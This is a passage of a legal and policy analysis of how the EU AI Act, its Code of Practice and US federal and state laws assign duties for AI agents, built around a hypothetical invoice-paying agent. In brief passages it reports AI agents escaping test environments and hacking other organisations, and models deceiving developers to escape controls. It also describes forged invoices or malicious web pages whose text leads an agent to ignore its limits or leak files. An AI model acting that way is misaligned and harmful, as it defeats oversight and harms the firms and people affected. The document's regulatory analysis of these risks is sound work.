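| Assessing and reducing systemic risks (Art. 55) | Systemic risk | AI Office |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents (Art. 55) | Systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Cybersecurity of the model and its physical infrastructure (Art. 55) | Systemic risk | AI Office |

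The information for builders matters most to a firm that makes an agent. Under Annex XII, it includes how the model can interact with outside software and what a builder needs to integrate it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a dedicated channel for builders who don't receive this information to complain to the AI Office. Article 53 requires the laboratory to describe its model to the invoice firm, but it doesn't require the firm to tell the laboratory anything in return, even that it has connected a payment service.

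The security duty also covers only the laboratory's side. The Code's minimum standard is for developers to protect a model against an attack by about ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. This protects the weights from theft but does not protect the invoice firm's bank login.

A provider doesn't need official approval before release, so this is not a licensing regime. A provider that follows the Code decides for itself whether the systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote down in advance. It then gives the AI Office a "Model Report" by the day the model goes on the market. The report explains that decision, lists the evaluation results and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This is far more information than McKernon and colleagues' form would have collected.

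### Tools and scaffolds in the Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves open how a provider should test a model. The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to GPAI models with systemic risk.

Article 55(2), as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets providers use a code to demonstrate compliance with the Act but reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised European standards. *Regulating AI Agents* therefore appears to overstate the Code's effect when it says that complying with the Code creates that presumption. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act and, according to the Future of Life Institute, should expect closer scrutiny.

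The second recital of the safety chapter states that the chapter concerns models and "not AI systems". The next sentence nevertheless asks providers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, how the surrounding system is built, which other programs may incorporate the model and how much computing power it will have when it runs. The glossary goes further and treats copies of a model with access to different tools as different versions of it. Much of an agent thus comes within the chapter's scope, though some parts get more attention than others:

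| Part of the agent | What the Code asks of the model's provider |
|---|---|
| Base model | Test its capabilities and tendencies, and look for unexpected behaviour |
| Scaffold | Test the model with scaffolding equivalent to its expected use |
| Tools | Treat access to tools as a source of risk, and test with them |
| Persistent memory | Nothing specific |
| Permissions | Treat the level of human oversight as a source of risk |
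| Other agents | Treat interaction, collusion and poor coordination as sources of risk |

Appendix 1.3 lists the sources of risk, which also include the capabilities to operate autonomously, plan over long periods and use a computer the way a person does. The list is open-ended, so a provider could add memory. Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 cover testing and require "state-of-the-art" methods for drawing out what a model can do, because a test with a poor scaffold can make a dangerous model look harmless. A provider might give the model better tools, more computing time or extra training before scoring it.

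Developers' publications partly show how they apply this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the testing reported by eight companies with Appendix 3.2. It records, for instance, hacking tests with flexible limits on how much text a model may generate, and weapons tests with results based on five attempts. Both practices usefully give the model more chances to succeed, but they wouldn't reveal much about an agent connected to a company's payroll.

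Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a provider must also update its Model Report after release if it has reason to believe that a change has seriously weakened its case for the model's safety. Examples include access to additional tools and changes in how customers integrate the model into their systems. If the provider makes such a change to the model, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. For the most capable models, an update is normally due at least every six months.

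A provider that sells an agent built on its own model must monitor the model as part of that agent. For agents that other companies build with it, the Code suggests looser methods, such as collecting user feedback and watching public forums.

Incident reports have the shortest deadlines. Measure 9.3 gives a provider two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. If another company runs the agent, the provider may find out only if someone tells it, so signatories also have to make it easier for builders and users to report incidents to them.

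### Which scaffolds must a provider foresee?

Providers can't test a model with every possible scaffold, so Appendix 3.2 narrows the task to matching the model's expected use. Providers should consider the integrations they plan for the model, and those already used with similar models if they know of them and can't rule out similar uses of their own model. They must also be at least as good as the relevant attackers at getting the most out of the model, so a scaffold that no one sells can still matter if such an attacker could write it.

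Agents that pay bills are now ordinary products, so a laboratory could hardly claim that it never expected its model to be used in one. But it can't foresee that a particular firm's scaffold repeats a payment after a timeout, that the agent's notes contain a forged account number, or that someone will raise the payment limit from €1,000 to €50,000. *Regulating AI Agents* argues more generally that some risks arise only from a specific combination of architecture, tools and surroundings, and that risk management therefore has to continue after deployment.

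On its most natural reading, Appendix 3.2 requires a provider to foresee kinds of scaffold but not individual ones. The number of users presumably matters too. One firm's new payment tool wouldn't undermine a Model Report, but a plug-in installed by half of the model's business customers might.

The condition that a provider must "know of" an integration could give companies a reason not to look for one. The monitoring duty partly prevents this, because its examples include searching software repositories and social media for patterns of use. A provider would be unlikely to miss a popular open-source scaffold such as OpenClaw, but it could easily miss a private one, especially if customers download the weights and run the model on their own computers.

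The AI Office needs to clarify these duties. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (May 2026), Gardhouse and Oueslati listed the meaning of "foreseeable" integration among the most urgent questions for providers. They also asked who should deal with harm that emerges when several agents interact and no single output is harmful. The Code recognises this kind of risk, but they found no guidance on how to reduce it or on whether the model provider is responsible for it.

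Better guidance still wouldn't bring the invoice agent's everyday failures into the chapter. Providers must always assess four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other risks, but a risk qualifies only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A single duplicate payment meets none of these conditions, but a flaw that let criminals divert payments from thousands of companies at once might meet all of them.

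### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies often retrain a model that someone else has developed. According to CMS, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use compute as the indicator, with a cut-off at one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the calculation is:

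(3 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ FLOP

A company would normally become a provider if it retrained this model using 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but not if it used 0.9 × 10²⁵. If the compute used to train the original model is unknown, the company can instead use a cutoff of one third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

Ordinary fine-tuning is nowhere near these amounts. Suppose the invoice firm trains the largest Llama 3 model on 100 million tokens of its own correspondence:

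6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The cut-off for that model is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 50,000 times as much. The firm would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

Adding a tool, memory or a new scaffold, or raising a payment limit, uses no training compute, so it never triggers the one-third rule, whatever the agent can then do. Chinese law is stricter about retraining, since even a modest modification can require a national filing. But a new tool doesn't make a developer the maker of the model under either system.

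A modifier that becomes a provider is responsible only for its own change. It can, for example, add a description of the new training data to the original documentation. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the Article 55 duties and must notify the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the guidelines.

A builder can also become a model's provider without doing any training, if the original developer has explicitly excluded the EU market and the builder sells a system containing the model there anyway. A small firm in that position would have to document a training process it knows almost nothing about.

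### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had duties under Chapter V since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the powers that the Commission now exercises through the AI Office:

- Article 91: request documents and information
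- Article 92: evaluate a model and demand access to it
- Article 93: order a provider to comply or reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- Article 101: fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access. Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission usually holds a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding.

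These powers are strong but poorly targeted when the problem is an agent. A recall could affect every agent that depends on the model, including those that work well. A restriction could be narrower, and Cornelißen suggests it might remove only certain versions or functions from the European market. An order to the model's provider would still not oblige the invoice firm to disconnect its payment service or restore the old limit. These powers create no new duties for companies that only build on a model through its API.

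The AI Office used them quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received a request, according to Cornelißen. The requests covered safety and security as well as copyright and transparency, and went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson who was asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents pointed out that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

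In October the Commission also asked for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, although lawyers dispute whether the Act covers agents that a laboratory is still testing. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

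## European Union: duties on the builder and user of an agent

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model has its own duties under the AI Act as the provider of an AI system. A person or body that uses the agent under its own authority is the deployer. These rules cover parts of an agent that Chapter V mostly leaves out, because an AI system includes its scaffold, tools, memory and permissions.

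But most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can't send an email, while the invoice agent normally isn't, whatever its payment limit. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

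### Why agents count as AI systems

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to agents clause by clause. The clause on autonomy covers both agents that ask permission before every step and agents that never ask. The clause on adaptation covers the memory an agent accumulates, and the clause on influencing environments covers its use of tools.

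The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on its help desk for the Act, also says that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a GPAI model are enough to cover them. It says only that agents will "typically" fall under these definitions, because the term "agent" has no legal definition and people use it for quite different software. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

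If agents were a separate category, lawmakers would have to draw a legal boundary between them and other software, and keep moving it. Nannini and colleagues think the Act uses a functional definition to avoid this. The drawback is that no duty applies to a system simply because it is an agent. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only once, as an example of emerging technology in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

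A firm that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer, because the Act also covers systems that a company develops and puts into service itself. The Shanghai firm that used its invoice agent only internally had nothing to file in China. The Act would cover a European firm in the same position, though the firm would have very few duties unless the agent was high-risk.

### Classification by purpose

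An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice.

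The "intended purpose" is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to common types of agent. A recruitment agent that screens CVs is high-risk. A finance agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payments is subject to data protection law but is not high-risk, unless it also assesses creditworthiness. If the invoice firm had its agent decide which private customers could pay in instalments, the agent would probably become high-risk, even if its model, scaffold and tools stayed the same. Raising its payment limit from €1,000 to €50,000 would not make it high-risk.

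There is a reasonable case for this. The high-risk rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a firm that loses its own money through careless settings has mostly harmed itself. The case is weaker when an agent's powers endanger other people, whatever its purpose. An office agent with access to personnel files could leak them after reading a malicious web page, even if its intended use is not on the list.

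An agent's intended purpose is especially hard to determine when its provider sells it for almost any office task. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that it was unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class simply by describing its product in harmless terms. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* proposed that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Under the draft, a disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude such uses if the provider's examples or advertising promote them.

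Under this reading, an assistant advertised for "all your office work" could be high-risk because office work includes sorting job applications. Many providers will presumably exclude the listed uses in all their materials, which is much cheaper than meeting the high-risk requirements, but customers may not obey the exclusion.

The draft also prevents builders from avoiding classification by splitting an agent into parts. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. A builder might divide a recruitment agent into a CV reader, a ranking module and an email writer, and claim the exemption for each. The compliance software company Enzai quotes the Commission as saying that "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system". According to the law firm Arthur Cox, this also applies to agentic systems whose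 linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

Human approval of an agent's decisions doesn't change the agent's classification, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. A recruitment agent is still high-risk if a manager confirms every rejection letter, although this helps the provider comply with the oversight rules.

The guidelines were apparently still a draft in early December. The Commission missed its original deadline of 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It published the draft for stakeholders to comment on. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

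Some cases will remain difficult to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a March 2023 study, which tested a draft of the Act, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The article also gives newer examples. It is unclear, for instance, whether an agent that trains a company's staff on the job falls under the entry on educational and vocational training institutions.

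### What high-risk status requires

The main duties, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, are these:

| Subject | Provider of the agent | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | No equivalent duty |
| Logging (Arts. 12, 26) | Build in automatic recording of events | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
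| Human oversight (Arts. 14, 26) | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign competent people with training and authority |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Reach an appropriate level and declare accuracy in the instructions | Follow the instructions |
| After release (Arts. 26, 72, 73) | Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Monitor use; suspend it and inform others if there is a risk |
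| EU database (Art. 49) | Register before release, for Annex III systems | Register use, if a public authority |

Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance, without approval from a regulator, so the public register is one of the few ways an outsider can learn that a system exists. The register covers systems, whereas the Commission's list covers models with systemic risk. The provider must complete the register entry, even if it relies on the Article 6(3) exemption, although the Omnibus shortened the form for exempt systems. A provider that relies on the exemption must also document why its system qualifies and show authorities that assessment on request.

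Some of these duties suit agents well. Nannini and colleagues conclude from Article 15's cybersecurity requirement that a provider should restrict an agent's privileges outside the model. For a payment agent, this means the scaffold should block any transfer above the limit. Instructing the model to respect the limit would not be enough, because a forged invoice could contain text that leads the model to ignore that instruction.

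Accuracy is harder to assess because it requires a standard for what counts as correct, which exists for paying an invoice but not for many other tasks. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities.

*Regulating AI Agents* also criticises the oversight rules. Article 14 calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state, which assumes that a person can follow what an agent is doing and that stopping it helps. Stopping an agent prevents its next payment but doesn't recover money the bank has already sent. Approval before each payment works better, though it takes up the manager's time. The Act also does little to make deployers use the controls. They must appoint a competent overseer and follow the instructions, but *Regulating AI Agents* doubts that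 this clearly obliges them to set up complex oversight procedures.

The Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. An agent that learns from notes in its persistent memory may drift away from the behaviour its provider assessed without anyone deciding to modify it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. A provider could address this by logging changes to memory or limiting what the agent can store.

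### What other agents owe

Outside the high-risk class, a few general rules apply. Article 5 bans certain practices, and the Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus removed the earlier duty to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

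Article 50's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published its guidelines on these duties on 20 July.

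If the invoice agent writes to suppliers, its provider will probably have to make sure the suppliers know they are corresponding with a machine. But the Act doesn't require the firm to log the agent's payments, record who raised the limit or register anything. Data protection and accounting law may require some records, though not because the firm uses an agent.

### When responsibility moves

Companies often buy an agent, rename it, connect new tools or use it for something its builder never planned. Article 25 determines when such a company takes over the provider's duties. It does so if it:

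- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose the invoice firm sells its agent to a recruitment agency, which uses it to sort job applications instead of bills. The agency has turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one, so it replaces the invoice firm as the provider of that particular system.

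If an agent isn't high-risk, giving it new permissions doesn't by itself shift responsibility for it. If the recruitment agency merely let the agent pay larger bills, it would still be a deployer. For a high-risk agent, a new permission could count as a substantial modification. This might happen if a recruitment agent were allowed to reject candidates without approval when the original provider had assessed it only with approval.

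The original provider must cooperate closely with the new one. Under the Omnibus, this includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The agency could hardly work these things out alone, since it didn't write the scaffold.

However, the original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Providers of general-purpose agents already have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses, because the draft guidelines would otherwise place their own products in the high-risk class. The same exclusion can release them from helping a customer who ignores it. The agency would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under this paragraph to the documents it needs.

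Article 25(4), which covers suppliers, might help somewhat. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party whose AI system, model, tools, services or components it uses. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council added AI models to this list, so a laboratory whose model runs inside a high-risk agent now needs such an agreement with the builder. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose AI model.

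It is unclear from the text whether a supplier that has opted out of the first duty still needs an agreement under the second. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that could settle the question.

The Omnibus also introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching either duty. Before that, a builder had less leverage over a supplier that refused to share information.

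### The postponed dates

The EU published the Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect three days later. High-risk duties had been due to start on 2 August 2026, but now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

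The delay covers the classification rules, the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the duties of providers and deployers, including Article 25. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 49, on registration. But Article 49 depends on the classification rules, so providers presumably have nothing to register until those apply.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit before that date, it can keep selling the same type and model without additional certification. This makes sense for a machine that a factory produces unchanged for years. Agents change far more often, and the Omnibus doesn't specify whether a new base model or payment tool is a significant change. A narrow reading of "significant" would let a recruitment agent released in November 2027 avoid the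 rules for a long time. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

### Who supervises

The AI Office supervises all GPAI models, but it shares the supervision of agents with national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products comply with the law. Under the amended Article 75, the division depends largely on whether the same corporate group made both the model and the agent:

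| Agent | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises its deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| Built by the model's own developer, used by a customer | AI Office | National authority |
| Built and used by the model's own developer | AI Office | AI Office |
| Part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | National authority, unless it is the same group |

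Even when the model's own developer builds the agent, national authorities remain responsible for agents in products covered by Annex I, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, and for some systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions.

This arrangement makes sense for a laboratory that sells its own agent, because one office can examine the model and the scaffold together. That office can inspect premises, demand access to the system and impose daily penalties. The invoice agent is in the first row, so if it made a dangerous mistake, a national authority would investigate the firm while the AI Office dealt with the laboratory. A national authority that suspects a system under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say what it intends to do, and an agent can make many payments in that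 time.

### Does the Act fit agents?

*Regulating AI Agents*, which Gardhouse and Oueslati wrote with the legal scholar Noam Kolt, accepts that the Act covers agents. It argues that the Act does so badly, in part because it ties duties to a particular model or system as it exists at release.

The article describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Testing it in Anthropic's offices would have given little warning of these failures.

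This seems a better argument against how the Act classifies systems than against its high-risk duties. Article 9 requires providers to manage risk throughout a high-risk system's life, and they must also monitor the system after release. A provider that ignored results like those from the newspaper's office would be in breach. But these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a vending machine agent isn't one.

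The article's second criticism is the "many-hands problem". One company trains the model, another writes the scaffold, others supply tools, and the deployer sets the permissions, so nobody sees the whole risk. If the invoice agent paid a bill twice, the evidence might be spread across all these companies. Providers must report a serious incident only if they can establish a causal link to their system, which is hard when the parts belong to different companies. Tool suppliers are neither model providers nor system providers, and the Act relies mainly on contracts to obtain their cooperation. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) similarly finds that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act suggest.

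The fines in the Omnibus make those contracts stronger than the article suggests. The contracts don't help with agents outside the high-risk class or with open-source tools. Several agents from different companies may also interact without any contract between the companies. For that case, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt suggest starting with a central body, such as the AI Office, that would pool the information authorities already collect.

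The article's third concern is monitoring. Authorities get most of their information before release and in periodic updates, but an agent's tools and surroundings can change at any time. The article favours continuous visibility into how agents behave, which would need more staff and expertise than regulators have. In late 2025, the AI Office had about 125 employees for all its work, while METR, a private organisation that mainly tests the risks of frontier agents, had 30 for that task alone.

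Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the law itself. They argue that the Act "already addresses in principle" the risks that agents increase, and that providers mostly need to work out what its requirements mean for tools, autonomy and changing behaviour. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on its field of use, its external actions and the people it affects, and the Act and other EU laws together cover all three. Their analysis relies partly on unfinished technical standards, and they acknowledge that, as of April 2026, providers had no official guidance on agents.

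The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nannini and colleagues argue convincingly that, for a high-risk agent, the Act reaches the scaffold, tools and memory, provided the standards turn out well. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt are more persuasive about agents whose powers grow while their stated purpose stays the same.

Nannini and colleagues advise every provider to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the invoice agent, that inventory would include the payment service. A careful firm would also record the limit and who last changed it. The AI Act doesn't require the firm to keep such a record, because paying suppliers is not a high-risk use.

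## United States: reporting rules, state laws and bills

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to register or report AI models. A presidential order created a reporting duty in 2023, and the next president revoked the order less than fifteen months later. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and a bill in Congress would replace much of them.

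Most of these rules, laws and bills apply to very large training runs, as the EU's rules on systemic risk do, and place duties on the company that trained the model. Rules about what an agent may do once deployed are scattered across banking supervision, liability law and voluntary standards.

| Text | Status | What triggers it | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked, January 2025 | Large training run or computing cluster | Company that trains the model or has the cluster |
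| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | Large, expensive training run | Model's developer, even for agents that others build on the model |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | In force in California; start in 2027 elsewhere | Large training run; more duties with high revenue | Model's developer |
| Executive order of June 2026 | In effect | Score on classified hacking tests | Nobody; developers volunteer |
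| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Large training run; more duties with high revenue and spending | Model's developer |
| Anthropic draft | Leaked draft | Smaller training run and high revenue | Model's developer |
| Bank model-risk guidance | Revised April 2026 | A bank's use of a model | Bank, but not for agents |

A firm in Chicago that ran the invoice agent would have no duties under any of them.

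### The reporting order of 2023

In October 2023, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Convergence Analysis noted in 2024 that no existing model had reached the main threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3 model would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach it, 2.6 times as many as it was trained on.

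Companies had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get a model to do harm. They also had to describe how they protected the training process and the weights. A separate duty covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At its full theoretical speed, such a cluster could train a model up to the threshold in less than two weeks:

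10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 12 days

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the order's reporting requirement. Each company would notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. The Bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. It never finalised the rule, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) recounts.

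Officials would have learned from the reports what a few laboratories were about to build, and on which machines. The reports could have covered other parts of an agent only in the red-team results, and only if testers had given the model tools. A developer that later connected the finished model to a web browser would not have had to report the change.

### SB 1047 and models "combined with other software"

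SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, came closer to covering agents than any of the laws that followed. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, and to "covered model derivatives", which included copies of such models "combined with other software". That describes an agent fairly well, so the invoice agent would have been a covered model derivative if it ran on a large enough model.

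The duties would still have fallen on the laboratory. A company that built on a covered model would have become a developer only if it retrained the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, so writing a scaffold would not have counted. The laboratory would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative caused "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It would also have had to take reasonable care that the actions of its model and derivatives could be traced back to them. That duty is closer to requiring a record of an agent's actions than anything in the later state laws.

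The laboratory also had to be able to shut down every copy and derivative it controlled. That would presumably include a model the laboratory served to an agent through an API, but not a copy running on a customer's own computers.

This approach would have kept laboratories from disclaiming responsibility for a disaster just because somebody else's software had turned the model's text into actions. The bill made an exception if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm. Laboratories can't foresee every scaffold, so they would have faced the same difficulty as under the EU's Code of Practice.

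Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. An earlier version had partly dealt with this problem. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, it also covered models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP if developers expected them to match what a model above that threshold could do in 2024.

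Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. This is an argument for regulating use, as the EU does with its high-risk class. The frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed still use training compute as the first test of which models they cover.

### The state laws

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's law closely. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

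| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Company with most duties | Whoever trained the model | Developer with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| What it publishes | Redacted safety protocol | Safety framework; report on each new or substantially modified model | Same as California |
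| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Duties that depend on tools or permissions | Indirectly, through derivatives | None stated | None stated |

Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits. Most of the Illinois law's duties, including reporting safety incidents, fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, and the duties to have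 a safety framework and an audit begin a year later.

Under the Illinois law, an independent auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with its obligations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer could pass the audit without anyone having tested an agent that runs on its model. Law firms nevertheless often describe these audits as audits of AI models.

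New York adds a register of large developers, not of their models. Each developer must file a disclosure statement, including details of who owns it, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The reports published under SB 53 could in theory cover tools, because they describe a model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. A developer must publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model, but its own safety framework determines what counts as substantial. The developer therefore decides whether letting its model operate a user's computer requires a new report.

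SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. It defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report harm from such a risk, as well as a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They must report theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. If an agent broke out of a test and copied another company's files but nobody was hurt, the developer would therefore not have to report it as a loss of control.

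An incident report under California's SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report has no set field for the tools the model had or who had granted it access. SB 53 also excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model didn't materially contribute. SB 1047 used nearly the same phrase to make laboratories responsible for other people's agents, but in SB 53 it mostly limits their responsibility.

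SB 53 is stronger on internal use because it requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Laboratories often use their most capable agents for their own research before releasing them, so the requirement covers some agents that no customer has seen and that China's filing rules leave out.

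### The voluntary order of June 2026

According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the Trump administration at first dismissed concerns that AI threatened national security, but changed its position in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. On 2 June the president signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that set up a voluntary scheme for such models.

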